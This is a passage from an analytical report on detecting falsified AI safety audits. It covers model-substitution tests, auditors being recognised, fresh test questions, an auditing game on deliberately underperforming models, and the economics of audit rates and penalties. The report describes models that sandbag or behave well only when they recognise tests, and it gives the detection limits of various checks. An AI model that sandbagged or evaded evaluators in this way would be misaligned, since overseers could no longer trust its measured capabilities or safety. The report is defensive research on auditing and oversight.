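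If the developer also inflated the scores of those 40 noncompliant systems, they would get the middle result a little more often. The auditor would then reject every middle result. Two-thirds of the 80 systems submitted as a 2 would still get the top result. That would leave the developer with about 53 approvals, as before, so it would gain nothing by disguising its noncompliant systems.

| γ | Auditor: hidden | Auditor: observable | Developer: hidden | Developer: observable |
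|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The auditor would get 0.40 with full information. The auditor gains most from observing falsification when γ is low, which is when it most needs help. In this example, the proposition covers γ below 1.25, and the auditor has nothing left to gain once γ reaches 1.5.

The figures for observable falsification are limits that the auditor can approach as closely as it likes. To get very close, it must give noncompliant systems the middle result almost as often as compliant ones, so that falsification reduces the value of the result only slightly. Making the difference larger lowers the auditor's payoff only a little. At γ = 0, giving the middle result to 36% of compliant systems and 23% of those between −2.5 and 0 would yield a payoff of 0.257 instead of 0.267.

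The test produces honest submissions only in the model with two levels of safety. With more levels, it again relies on compliant developers to inflate their scores. This was already awkward when the auditor couldn't see the falsification, and it is more so here because the auditor would have a record of it and still approve the systems.

### When detection is imperfect

All these results assume that the auditor sees the falsification plan exactly and every time. Perez-Richet and Skreta did not model imperfect detection, though they expect devaluation to keep working. Whether it works depends on what kind of errors the auditor makes.

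The auditor may catch some disguised systems and miss others. Suppose it uses the pass-fail test, rejects every disguised system it catches and never mistakes an undisguised system for a disguised one. If it catches half, the developer disguises 60 systems instead of 30, so 30 still get through and the auditor still gets 0. Better detection only leads to more falsification until the auditor catches 57%, when the developer is already disguising all 70. If the auditor catches 80%, 14 get through and it gets 0.32.

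Ederer and Min find this pattern in a model where a sender tries to persuade a receiver who can sometimes detect lies. The sender makes up for moderate detection by lying more, and the receiver benefits only once the probability of detection is high enough. In a later version, Ederer and Min report that their main insights also hold for other detection technologies. An auditor with a pass-fail test may therefore gain nothing from a detector with a respectable catch rate.

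The auditor might instead see the whole plan some of the time and otherwise assume that the developer was honest. The original three-result test then fails, because a developer that disguises 30 systems gets 40 approvals if the auditor sees the plan and about 66 if it doesn't. The auditor can make the developer honest again by giving the middle result more often, which gives the developer more to lose. If the auditor sees the plan 80% of the time, it can still get 0.36 with a test of this form. It gets 0.30 at 60% and 0.20 at 50%. It gets nothing at 40% or below, because the developer can disguise everything and rely on the auditor not noticing.

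False alarms are harder to deal with. If a test works so well that nobody falsifies, every alarm must be false. An auditor that understands this has no reason to act on an alarm, and if the developer foresees that, it loses its reason to stay honest. The three-result test avoids the problem only because its middle result is worth exactly 0, so the auditor loses nothing by rejecting it after an alarm. In the test with many grades, a grade that indicates a 60% chance of compliance is worth approving even after an alarm if the auditor believes that the developer is honest. The auditor would therefore have to commit in advance to acting on alarms, including false ones.

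An auditor with an unreliable detector might also want to collect its own evidence. *Communication with Costly and Detectable Falsification* (Redlicki and Redlicki, 2022) studies an interest group that can falsify scientific evidence at a cost and a policy maker who detects this with some probability. The policy maker can also acquire independent evidence privately. In some circumstances, this gives the interest group a stronger incentive to falsify, and better independent evidence can leave the policy maker worse off. One possible reason is that a developer gains nothing from falsifying its submission if the auditor would reject the system regardless, but might win approval by doing so if the auditor's own tests look fairly good. Nobody has yet shown how to design the main test, the detector and the independent checks together, so an auditor can't assume that adding one will make the others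 more useful.

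## How well falsification can be detected in AI evaluations

The tests designed for observable falsification work only if the auditor usually notices falsification and seldom accuses an honest developer. A method's detection rate is the share of falsified submissions it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of honest submissions it flags. In the earlier three-result example, an auditor that saw the developer's plan 80% of the time kept most of the benefit of observing it, while one that saw it 40% of the time got no benefit. Auditors can now detect some forms of falsification in AI evaluations often enough for these tests to work, but in practice they still can't detect others.

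### Comparing the tested model with the one on sale

Most research on model substitution is about resellers, which sell access to another company's model and can save money by serving a cheaper one. A safety auditor can use the methods from this research on a developer. The auditor records how the model behaves during the audit, then queries the public service as an ordinary customer and checks whether the same model is answering.

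Language models choose their words partly at random, so the auditor has to compare two collections of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to two services and measured how alike two answers were by counting the positions where they had the same word fragment. If *k* is that count, the distance between the services is

E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

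where *x* and *x*′ are answers from one service and *y* and *y*′ are answers from the other. If the same model is behind both, answers from different services are as alike as answers from the same one, and the distance is zero on average. The auditor works out how large a distance chance alone would produce, and sets the alarm so that it goes off for 5% of honest services.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues' test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that had a watermark in their text or ran at lower numerical precision to save money. It caught every swap between unrelated models and about three-quarters of swaps between closely related models in Meta's Llama family. In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, spending less than $1 on each. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the model Meta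 had published.

A provider can weaken this test by using a substitute model for only some answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed a Llama model's answers with those of a lower-precision copy. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the service barely more often than it would have flagged an honest one. Other text-based methods also failed. Classifiers trained to tell the copies from the originals were right about half the time, as guessing would be, and benchmark scores were too similar to separate them reliably.

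### Newer tests for partial substitution

Honest providers also change a model's answers by choosing how much randomness to allow or by penalising repetition. An auditor that doesn't know these settings can mistake them for substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, separates the two by noting that a change of settings shifts all the answers together, whereas a substitute produces individual answers that the claimed model would find very surprising. The auditor runs each answer through its own copy of the claimed model and calculates

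*z* = Σ(*sₜ* − *Hₜ*) / √(Σ*σₜ*²)

where *sₜ* measures how surprising the word fragment at position *t* is to the model, *Hₜ* is the surprise the model would expect there on average, and *σₜ*² is the variance of that surprise. The auditor then finds the randomness setting at which the scores balance around zero, and counts the answers whose *z* is still above 3. It raises the alarm if the count is higher than honest service would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 plausible settings.

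Across 26 honest services, the false alarm rate was never above 6.9%. The company then simulated services that substituted another model on 10% of requests. With 200 requests, the test caught at least 69% of these services in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. But in one combination it caught none, even with 400 requests. In that case, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. When another host served that older release, the test caught it 69% of the time.

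*API-TAIL* also reports that two older tests, when adjusted to tolerate the same range of honest settings, caught nothing at 10% substitution. One was the test by Gao and colleagues. The other, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), compares each answer with about 100 from the auditor's own copy of the model. TokenRhythm adapted both tests itself, so the result needs independent confirmation.

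*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests a model without needing its weights, the numbers that define it, by asking for obscure numerical facts. A model often gives the same wrong answer to such a question every time, while other models give different answers. The auditor collects questions that the genuine model answers consistently, stores its answers, and measures how often it still contradicts them. The auditor then flags a suspect service if it contradicts the stored answers significantly more often than the genuine model does.

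Across 16 commercial services, KBF caught all 155 cases where a cheaper or similarly priced model was substituted, and never flagged a genuine model. Sixteen trials without a false alarm are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because that result would not be surprising even if the true rate were as high as 17%. Another 30 trials under varied settings also produced no false alarms. In simulations, the method caught 95% of services that substituted another model on 15% of requests. An audit of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, cost about $0.67, not counting question preparation.

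Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask for random numbers or strings instead, because each model deviates from randomness in its own way. Their test, IRIS, used 80 requests per service and caught an average of 85% of services that substituted another model on 30% of requests, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. The detection rate covers 218 of the 272 model pairs they considered and excludes 54 in which the models were close relatives or the claimed model had no distinctive pattern.

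Zhang, Zhang and Qin also derive how many requests such an audit needs. Let ε be the share of requests that go to the substitute, *q* the chance that one of its answers gives it away, and δ the acceptable chance of missing it. If a single giveaway is enough to raise the alarm, the auditor needs

*m* = ln(1/δ) / (ε*q*)

requests. With 10% substitution, half of the substitute's answers giving it away and a 5% chance of missing it, this comes to 60. With 1% substitution, it comes to 600. The rule also requires honest answers to look like giveaways very rarely, less than once in 1,200 for the audit with 60 requests if the false alarm rate is to stay below 5%. When the two models are too similar for that, the number of requests grows with 1/ε² instead, so going from 10% to 1% substitution multiplies it by 100.

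### What a mismatch means

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developer doesn't offer it. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a service's answers with those of a library of known models. The team checked its methods on six services it had set up itself, three that supplied the advertised model and three that substituted another. The fingerprint test had a false alarm rate of 3% and missed 5% of substitutions, while the test by Gao and colleagues had a false alarm rate of 4.7% and missed 18.7%. At the fingerprint test's 3% rate, false alarms would account for fewer than one of the eleven failures.

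The mismatch also affected safety results. Under one attack meant to trick Gemini 2.5 Flash into giving harmful answers, the official service scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the three shadow services scored about 0.67. Testing the model through a shadow service would have made it seem safer than it was.

A mismatch can occur without any intent to deceive. IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same open-weight model (one whose weights are public) because the providers ran it at different precisions or on different software. In a safety audit, a mismatch would justify asking the developer for an explanation, but it would be a poor basis for an automatic penalty.

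The methods also need a trustworthy reference. KBF uses the developer's official service as its reference, which doesn't help if the developer is already running the substitute there. The auditor therefore has to take the fingerprint from the model it tested. API-TAIL needs a copy of that model's weights, which the developer of a closed model would have to hand over.

A dishonest reseller wants a much cheaper model, so it tends to substitute one that is clearly different. A developer that wants to pass a safety audit would choose a closer substitute. It could submit a slightly retrained version of the model it sells, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick. The two versions would probably recall the same obscure facts, so KBF might not tell them apart, and IRIS also has difficulty with closely related models. The published detection rates therefore likely overstate how well these methods would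 work in a safety audit.

### Finer measurements and later changes

Small differences are easier to find if the service reveals log-probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each possible next word fragment. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a single letter several times and requests one fragment in reply each time. The test averages the log-probability of each possible fragment and checks whether the averages have changed since an earlier date.

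The log-probability method was tested for sensitivity on 58 altered versions of each of five small models, some changed by only one extra step of training. It scored 0.915 overall, where 1 means always ranking a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one and 0.5 is guessing. The older test by Gao and colleagues scored 0.670. Checking a service every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with the log-probability method and $146 with the older test.

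Monitoring a model after approval matters because approval usually applies to the model at one moment. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, mention HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a software update that HP had programmed to take effect months later. An auditor that recorded a model's log-probabilities on the day of approval could later notice a comparable change.

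The method can't show what changed or why, so routine maintenance may trigger it too. A developer can also block it by withholding log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. An auditor with no right to them has to rely on the weaker text-based tests.

### When the developer recognises the auditor

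All of these tests rely on the service treating the auditor like any other customer. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises likely test questions, answers them with the genuine model and uses a cheaper model for all other requests. If it recognises every audit request, the auditor sees only the genuine model's answers, and no statistical test can do better than chance, however many requests the auditor sends.

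To an auditor, a provider that recognises only some of the audit requests looks the same as one that substitutes only some of the time. If a provider uses the substitute for all ordinary users but recognises 95% of the auditor's requests and answers those with the genuine model, the auditor sees 5% substitution. With 200 requests, API-TAIL's detection rate at that level was between 9% and 95% for the main substitutes in its four experiments. If the provider recognises 90% of the requests, the auditor sees 10% substitution, and the detection rates are between 33% and 100%.

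Safety tests are also less informative when an AI can recognise them. Kovařík and colleagues consider an AI coding assistant that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, where the unsafe version sabotages 1% of its tasks. If the assistant completes 1,000 test tasks without sabotage, the chance that it is unsafe falls below 1 in 20,000. But if the unsafe version recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, the same result leaves a 27% chance that the assistant is unsafe. If it recognises 99%, the chance is 47.5%, close to the 50% before testing. Their paper is mainly about AI systems that act strategically on their own account, but the arithmetic also applies to a developer that builds in a test detector, as Volkswagen did.

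A developer falsifies a safety audit only if it treats the auditor's requests differently from the same requests made by others, which requires recognising the auditor. Sending every harmful-looking request to a more cautious model, regardless of who made it, makes the service safer and doesn't falsify the test. The auditor can make itself harder to recognise by using ordinary customer accounts, spreading its requests over time and writing new ones for each audit. KBF's questions look like normal use and are easy to replace, whereas repeated requests for random digits stand out.

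Outside data is even more useful. Users can give the auditor records of their own conversations, and because the developer has already answered those requests, it can't give them special treatment. The auditor can compare the answers with those of the model it tested, although users who volunteer their records may not be typical. Requests that the developer couldn't have predicted also make it harder to use the tactic described in *Fairness Auditing*, in which the deployed model matches the approved one only on inspected cases.

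Knowing how honest providers run their models matters more to an auditor than knowing which substitute to expect. When the auditor doesn't know the substitute, IRIS's average detection rate falls only from 85% to 78%, although the auditor then gets only a lower limit on how much traffic went to it. In API-TAIL's experiments, the model developer's own honest service would have failed the test if the auditor had not included repetition penalties among the plausible settings.

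### Fresh questions and repeated tests

An auditor can check whether a developer trained its model on a test by writing comparable new questions and looking for a drop in the score. In the example that began this report, the model refused 93% of harmful requests on the official test and 84% elsewhere. With 400 official requests, 400 new ones and a 5% false alarm rate, the auditor will detect a true gap of nine points about 99% of the time, but a gap of three points, from 93% to 90%, only 45% of the time. To detect the smaller gap 90% of the time, the auditor needs about 1,500 requests of each kind.

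These figures cover only sampling error. The new requests may also be harder, which would make an honest developer look guilty. The auditor can check for this by testing other models on both sets. If their scores all drop by three points, the difference probably lies in the requests. The auditor also needs new requests for each audit if the developer hosts the model and can record the requests.

A gap is also hard to see without a clean comparison. The Soofi S team mistook the effect of leaked test questions for normal progress, and outsiders found the error only because the training data was public. An auditor with access to a developer's training data can search it for the test questions, but might miss reworded versions and has to trust that the developer handed over all the data.

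Fresh questions let the auditor come close to observing this kind of falsification. They also give an estimate of the true refusal rate, so the auditor needs the gap between that estimate and the developer's reported rate only to penalise the developer or to use devaluation as a deterrent.

Repeating the test with new requests can also expose a developer that submitted its luckiest variant. In the earlier example, with 400 requests and a pass mark of 90%, a variant that truly refuses 88% and passed by luck will fail a second test about seven times out of eight. However, a system that truly refuses 92% will fail about 6% of the time, and one exactly at 90% will fail almost half the time. A failed repeat is therefore weak evidence of cheating when a system is near the pass mark. The repeat doesn't reveal how many variants the developer tried, so the auditor needs complete records of the developer's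 test runs to find that out.

### Certifying the test run

The auditor can ask for proof of which model produced the answers instead of inferring it from the answers themselves. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that can issue a signed statement of which software and model weights it is running. The auditor compares this statement with a fingerprint of the approved files. The auditor then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, but no longer has to rely on the developer's word for which model ran.

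Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed a small Llama model. The protected version produced 2.9% less text per second than the ordinary one with 64 simultaneous requests, and 15.4% less with a single request. The delay before the first word was 9–16% longer. They consider the slowdown manageable and think the main obstacle is getting providers to install the necessary hardware and software and issue the statements.

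A developer could also use a cryptographic proof of computation to show that a particular model produced a particular answer. This would require no special hardware and would keep the weights secret. Cai and colleagues note that such proofs still take a great deal of computation for large models.

*DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests that compare the general pattern of answers from those that also use the random seed behind each answer. An auditor that knows the seed and has the model's weights can try to reproduce a single answer instead of comparing thousands. But it can't require an exact match. When Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling and sent 100 prompts to several providers of open models, the answers never fully matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

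All of these methods certify that a particular model produced particular answers. They certify that customers get the same model only if the public service also issues statements and someone checks them continuously. They also don't show that the test was sound. A developer can get a valid certificate for an inflated score by training the model on the test questions, or by testing twenty variants and submitting the one that scored highest by luck.

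### Finding understated capabilities

A model tested for dangerous capabilities may be able to do more than it shows. The UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI, with a researcher from Anthropic, tested how well evaluators can detect this (Taylor, Black et al., 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tasks. A second team had to identify those two without knowing how the first team had made them.

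In the first phase, the second team could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity, but could not train the models. After 160 hours, it had classified only one of the five models correctly. It strongly suspected all three harmless models, and the only model it would have cleared for release was one of the two underperformers. Measurements of internal activity had pointed to one underperformer, but they also produced false alarms, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

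In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored both underperforming models to full performance every time anyone tried it, but the team ran out of time to try it on all the relevant tasks. The training also raised the scores of some harmless models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. The team classified two of the five models correctly. Later analysis suggested that if the team had finished the training, it would probably have caught the second underperformer and cleared one more harmless model, but some false alarms would still have been hard to avoid.

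An exercise with five models and one team of testers can't establish an error rate. The team that made the models trained them specifically to underperform, so it is a fair stand-in for a dishonest developer, but the results are less informative about models that underperform for other reasons. Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained this way may regain their abilities unusually easily.

An auditor may only need to restore the model's performance. It can train every submission on a few correct demonstrations before testing it and base its decision on the higher score, regardless of whether the original score was low because of deception or carelessness. To do this, the auditor needs permission to train the model and someone who can supply correct solutions to the kind of dangerous task being tested, because demonstrations from other tasks didn't work. The auditor would still have to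 check training records or ask the staff to find out who was responsible for the low score.

### How much access the auditor needs

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a rigorous audit requires more than the ability to query a model. Later results support this in two cases. Auditors in the game needed to train the models to detect understated capability reliably, and log-probabilities were much more sensitive than text to small changes. But text alone has been more useful for detecting clear-cut substitution than Cai and colleagues expected in 2025.

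An auditor who has the complete weights still doesn't know which model the public service is running. Without the developer's cooperation, the only way to find out is to query the service as a customer would. Access to the model does little to help detect altered incident records. For that, the auditor has to compare the developer's files with customers' records and staff recollections, and may never discover an incident that left no trace outside the company.

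In the table, the figures for training on the test and for lucky variants are the calculations above, and the rest are measurements.

| Form of falsification | Closer to | Best method | Access needed | Known error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly different model on sale | Observable, unless the developer recognises the auditor | Text-based comparison | Queries as a customer, plus a trusted reference or the weights | Fang and colleagues: 0 of 155 full substitutions missed, 0 of 16 genuine services flagged. *API-TAIL*: at most 6.9% false alarms; at 10% substitution, at most 31% missed in 13 of 16 settings |
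| Slightly altered model, or a change after approval | Observable with log-probabilities, otherwise mostly hidden | Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities from the tested model and the public service | Chauvin and colleagues: overall score of 0.915, where 1 is perfect |
| Training on the test | Observable for large gaps | Fresh questions | Queries the developer can't anticipate | With 400 requests of each kind and 5% false alarms: 1% missed for a nine-point gap, 55% for a three-point gap |
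| Best of many variants | Lucky score observable, number of attempts hidden | Repeating the test with new requests | Queries, plus complete test records | With 400 requests and a pass mark of 90%: 12% missed at a true rate of 88%, 6% false alarms at 92% |
| Understated capability | True capability partly observable, intent hidden | Training on a correct demonstration | Permission to train the model | Taylor and colleagues: 3 of 5 models misclassified; too few for a rate |
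| Altered or missing incident records | Hidden | Comparison with outside records | Documents, customers and staff | None known |

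## How often to check and how heavily to penalise

Few auditors have the resources to retrain every model they receive, or to compare every developer's incident files with customers' records. An auditor can instead accept most passing submissions without further checks, check a few thoroughly, and penalise any developer it catches falsifying results or records. It then has to decide how many submissions to check and how large the penalty should be.

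### The deterrence condition

Suppose a developer has a noncompliant system, so an honest submission fails and earns it nothing. Let *g* be the value of approval, *c* the falsification cost, *F* the penalty, and *p* the audit rate, meaning the probability that the auditor checks a passing submission against the truth. Assume for now that a check always detects falsification and never produces a false positive.

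A developer that falsifies gives up *c* whatever happens. It gets *g* if no check takes place and loses *F* if one does, so its expected payoff is

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pF* − *c*

Honesty pays at least as well when this is zero or less, which means

*p* ≥ (*g* − *c*)/(*g* + *F*)

The numerator is what a developer gains from an undetected lie, and the denominator is what it loses if a check catches the lie, which is the value of the approval plus the penalty. If *g* = 1, *F* = 4 and *c* = 0, the auditor must check 20% of passing submissions. If *c* is 0.5 instead, 10% is enough.

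When falsification is hidden and free, the auditor can learn nothing from tests alone. But if it checks a fifth of all passes and can commit to doing so, noncompliant developers have nothing to gain by falsifying. If 40 of 100 submitted systems are compliant, those 40 pass honestly, and the auditor checks eight of them.

If a check exposes falsification only with probability *d*, the auditor has to make up for the misses:

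*p* ≥ (*g* − *c*)/(*d*(*g* + *F*))

With *c* = 0 and *F* = 4, an auditor whose check catches half of all falsifiers needs to audit 40% of submissions to deter falsification. If the check catches fewer than 20%, even auditing every submission won't deter developers. Nobody knows the detection rate for altered incident records, so an auditor can't tell whether any audit rate would be high enough to deter them.

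### Which submissions to check

An auditor gains nothing by checking a failing score, because no developer that wants approval would fake one. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020) work out how to divide a limited number of checks among the passing reports. In their model, an agency gives a benefit to everyone who scores above a threshold. The only deterrent to lying is that anyone the agency catches loses the benefit and pays a fine.

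The agency already knows some facts about each applicant, and these may prove that a report is false. They may also prove that it is true, because nobody with that background could have scored below the threshold. The agency should check every report it knows to be false and none that it knows to be true. It should then spread the remaining checks evenly over the passing reports that could be true or false. If it checked some of these less often, liars would submit those.

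Spreading checks evenly is no longer the cheapest policy when bigger lies cost the developer more. In the uniform example at γ = 1.3, suppose the auditor sets the pass mark at the baseline and the penalty at 4. A developer just below the baseline can fake a bare pass at almost no cost, but faking a score of 1 costs it 0.65 and faking a 2 costs it 0.87. The auditor therefore has to check 20% of bare passes, but only 7% of submissions at 1 and less than 3% of those at 2.

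On average, that is about 8% of passes. The auditor gets 0.40 per submission before paying for the checks, and every developer is honest. Without checks, the best test gave it 0.39 and relied on compliant developers to lie. The highest scores need the fewest checks here, even though they may look the most suspicious. The required rate varies less with the score if the cost of falsifying is mostly fixed. In the earlier example of such a cost, it falls only from 14% for a bare pass at 90 to 11% for a perfect score.

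### Why random checks are cheaper

The economic theory of such checks, called costly state verification, began with Townsend's work on contracts. His verification rule is deterministic, so each report either always leads to a check or never does. The best contract then resembles an ordinary loan, in which either the borrower pays a fixed amount and nobody checks, or it says it can't pay and the lender verifies the claim. A borrower benefits from looking poor, so the lender checks the bad reports, whereas a safety auditor checks the good ones.

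Under a deterministic rule, an auditor would have to check all 40 passes, instead of eight, to deter falsification. The developer would then face a certain loss of 5 for a lie worth 1. Checking each pass with a probability of 20% reduces the expected loss to 1, which is enough to deter the lie, and saves four-fifths of the work. Checking every fifth submission in order of arrival would not achieve this, because a developer that knew its place in the queue would know whether it was safe to falsify.

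*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) studies random checks by an authority that collects money from a person whose wealth it doesn't know. The person doesn't mind risk but can't pay more than they have. In the best scheme, the authority checks people less often the more wealth they report, and it gives money back to those it checks and finds honest. *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) allows the person to dislike risk and gives conditions under which random checks are still best. All three models assume that lying is free and that checks never err.

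### Many developers and the worst equilibrium

The tests in earlier sections often left developers indifferent between honesty and falsification, on the assumption that they would then do what the auditor wanted. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* studies a large number of applicants and instead assumes that, whenever several equilibria are possible, they play the one that is worst for the auditor.

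In one of its examples, half of the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to 2. An applicant entitled to 1 can claim 2, but loses 4 if the auditor checks. At an audit rate of *p*, lying is worth 2 − 4*p* and honesty is worth 1, so the two are equal when *p* is 25%. Just above that rate, everyone is honest and the auditor's payoff is nearly 1.875 per applicant. At exactly 25%, all the applicants entitled to 1 may lie, which reduces the auditor's payoff to 0.25.

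No audit rate is exactly optimal in this example. The auditor always gains a little by lowering its rate towards 25%, but at exactly 25% it may lose almost everything. In the earlier case, it should therefore check slightly more than 20% of passes. The extra checks cost little and also protect the auditor if it has slightly overestimated the penalty or the falsification cost.

Suppose there are more than two levels, and let *u* be the most anyone can expect to get from a false claim. Applicants whose honest payment is above *u* tell the truth, and those whose honest payment is below *u* lie, choosing whichever claim is worth *u*. The auditor only has to decide where to set this cut-off and which false claim to leave most attractive. With *m* levels there are about *m*² combinations, few enough for a computer to search. The best policy may leave some applicants lying because deterring them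 would cost more than their lies do.

A fixed number of checks gives less protection than a fixed audit rate. Suppose the auditor has ten checks for 100 submissions, 40 of them compliant, and the penalty is 4. If only the compliant systems pass, the auditor checks a quarter of them and nobody gains by falsifying, so this outcome is an equilibrium. If everyone falsifies, 100 systems pass and the auditor checks one in ten. Falsifying is then worth 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so developers keep doing it and this outcome is also an equilibrium.

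The budget formula in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* implies that mass falsification remains an equilibrium here unless the auditor has the capacity for more than 20 checks. An auditor with that capacity can prevent mass falsification by promising to use all of it if more systems pass than expected. If the promise works, the auditor needs to carry out only slightly more than eight checks. An audit body staffed only for the checks it normally carries out would therefore be too small to deter mass falsification.

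This argument assumes so many applicants that no single one affects the totals, which is less realistic for the few companies that build the most advanced AI models. The auditor also has to know how many systems should pass. If it doesn't, it can use the paper's method for learning good audit rates over repeated rounds. But the average loss per round shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, which is slow for an auditor that sees a few models a year.

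### When there are several things to falsify

A developer that can't safely inflate its test score might remove incidents from its logs instead. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) lets the auditor set a separate audit rate for each feature that applicants can fake. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules for people who change what they show in response to the rule. In most earlier models, the decision maker could respond to an easily faked feature only by giving it less weight or ignoring it, even if it was informative about honest applicants.

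Applicants in the model can also improve for real. If *b* is the cost of doing so and *cⱼ* the cost of faking feature *j*, an applicant has no reason to fake that feature when

*pⱼ* ≥ (min{*b*, *g*} − *cⱼ*)/(*g* + *F*)

If real improvement costs more than approval is worth, the condition for deterring falsification is the same as before. If it costs less, the auditor can check less often, and the cheaper improvement is, the less checking is needed, because a developer will falsify only if that is more profitable than improving. Suppose a developer could make its system compliant for 0.3, falsification is free and the penalty is 4. An audit rate of 6% would then deter falsification, compared with 20% if the developer had no affordable way to comply.

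Ebrahimi and Franceschetti illustrate this with a loan applicant who gains 1 from approval and, if caught faking, loses that gain and incurs a penalty of 1. Earning a credential would cost 0.6, faking income 0.3 and faking assets 0.2. An audit rate of 5% adds an expected 0.1 to the cost of either fake, so the applicant fakes assets. A rate of 40% adds 0.8, so the applicant earns the credential. The lowest audit rates that deter faking are 15% for income and 20% for assets. If the lender checked only assets, the applicant would fake income instead.

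The more weight the scoring rule gives a feature, the less of it an applicant needs to fake to pass, so the audit rate must be higher. The auditor should therefore choose the scoring rule and the checks together. This becomes difficult when different developers can fake different combinations of features and the number of checks is fixed, because checks on one feature are wasted on a developer that can cheat another way. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that finding the best allocation is then NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The problem becomes manageable if the auditor can buy as many checks as it likes at a fixed price each and counts only the developers it deters.

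These results assume that a small falsification is as easy to detect as a large one. In AI evaluations, large falsifications are often much easier to detect, so a developer might prefer several small ones to one large one. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that this can happen in their model too.

### Why penalties can't be unlimited

The deterrence condition seems to favour a very high penalty and very few checks. If falsification is free and the penalty *F* is 99 instead of 4, an audit rate of 1% is enough. Gary Becker's 1968 work on the economics of crime is the classic source for this reasoning. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* proves a version of it. A higher penalty never hurts the auditor, because the auditor can reduce its audit rate in proportion without changing anyone's behaviour.

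A developer can't pay more than it has, which limits how heavy a penalty can be. If release is worth $50 million, a penalty of 4 is $200 million. A start-up that would go bankrupt after losing $20 million faces an effective penalty of only 0.4, so the auditor would have to check 71% of its passes instead of 20%. When one audit rate applies to everyone, the developers with the least to lose are the last to become honest as the rate rises. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that it may be best to let some of them keep falsifying, because checking everybody often enough to stop them would cost too much. Some remaining falsification therefore doesn't prove that the audit rate is wrong.

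The proof also assumes that checks never accuse an honest developer. Let *a* be the probability that a check does so. An honest developer with a compliant system then loses *pa*(*g* + *F*) on average. At the lowest audit rate that deters falsification, this equals

(*a*/*d*)(*g* − *c*)

The size of the penalty does not change how much honest developers lose on average. If *a* is 5%, *d* is 100% and falsification is free, they lose 5% of the value of approval. With *F* = 4, the auditor wrongly accuses one in 100 honest developers that pass, and each loses five times the value of approval. With *F* = 99, it wrongly accuses one in 2,000, and each loses 100 times the value of approval.

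A rare, ruinous mistake is usually worse than several smaller ones with the same total cost, since it could destroy a company that did nothing wrong. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti therefore assume that the harm of a false accusation grows faster than the penalty. If it grows with the square of the total loss *g* + *F*, the best total loss is

√(2(*qa* + *k*)/(κ*qa*))

where *q* is the share of compliant systems, *k* the cost per submission of checking everyone and κ the weight on harm to the wrongly accused. Suppose *q* = 0.4, *k* = 0.1, κ = 0.48 and falsification is free. With a 5% false accusation rate, the best penalty is 4, with an audit rate of 20%. If the error rate rises to 20%, the best penalty falls to about 2.1 and the audit rate rises to 33%. An authority that ignored the harm to honest developers would always choose the largest penalty the law allowed.

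False accusations also make it harmful to check too often. Suppose again that there are 100 submissions, 40 of them compliant, with a penalty of 4 and a 5% false accusation rate. At an audit rate of 19%, all the noncompliant developers still falsify, and the auditor makes about 51 correct decisions. At 20%, they stop falsifying, and the auditor makes 99.6 correct decisions. If the auditor checks everyone, that number falls to 98, because the extra checks can only lead to false accusations against honest developers.

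The damage is much greater if the penalty is 99. At any audit rate above 20%, honest developers expect to lose more from a false accusation than approval is worth, so they stop applying. The auditor then approves nobody and gets only the 60 noncompliant systems right. An auditor that raised its penalty from 4 to 99 but kept checking a little over 20% of passes would cause this outcome, although a rate of 1% would be enough.

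More reliable checks reduce the problem. Suppose a check detects 69% of falsification and wrongly accuses 6.9% of honest developers, which is roughly what API-TAIL achieved in its less favourable successful settings. Honest developers then lose 10% of the value of approval. Now suppose the auditor repeats the check on every developer that fails and penalises only those that fail twice. If the errors are independent, detection falls to 48% and false accusations to 0.5%. The auditor has to run the first check on 42% of passes instead of 29%, but honest developers lose only 1%. The errors may well not be independent, because an honest developer with unusual server settings could fail both times, so the second check should use a different method.

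### Developers that invest in hiding

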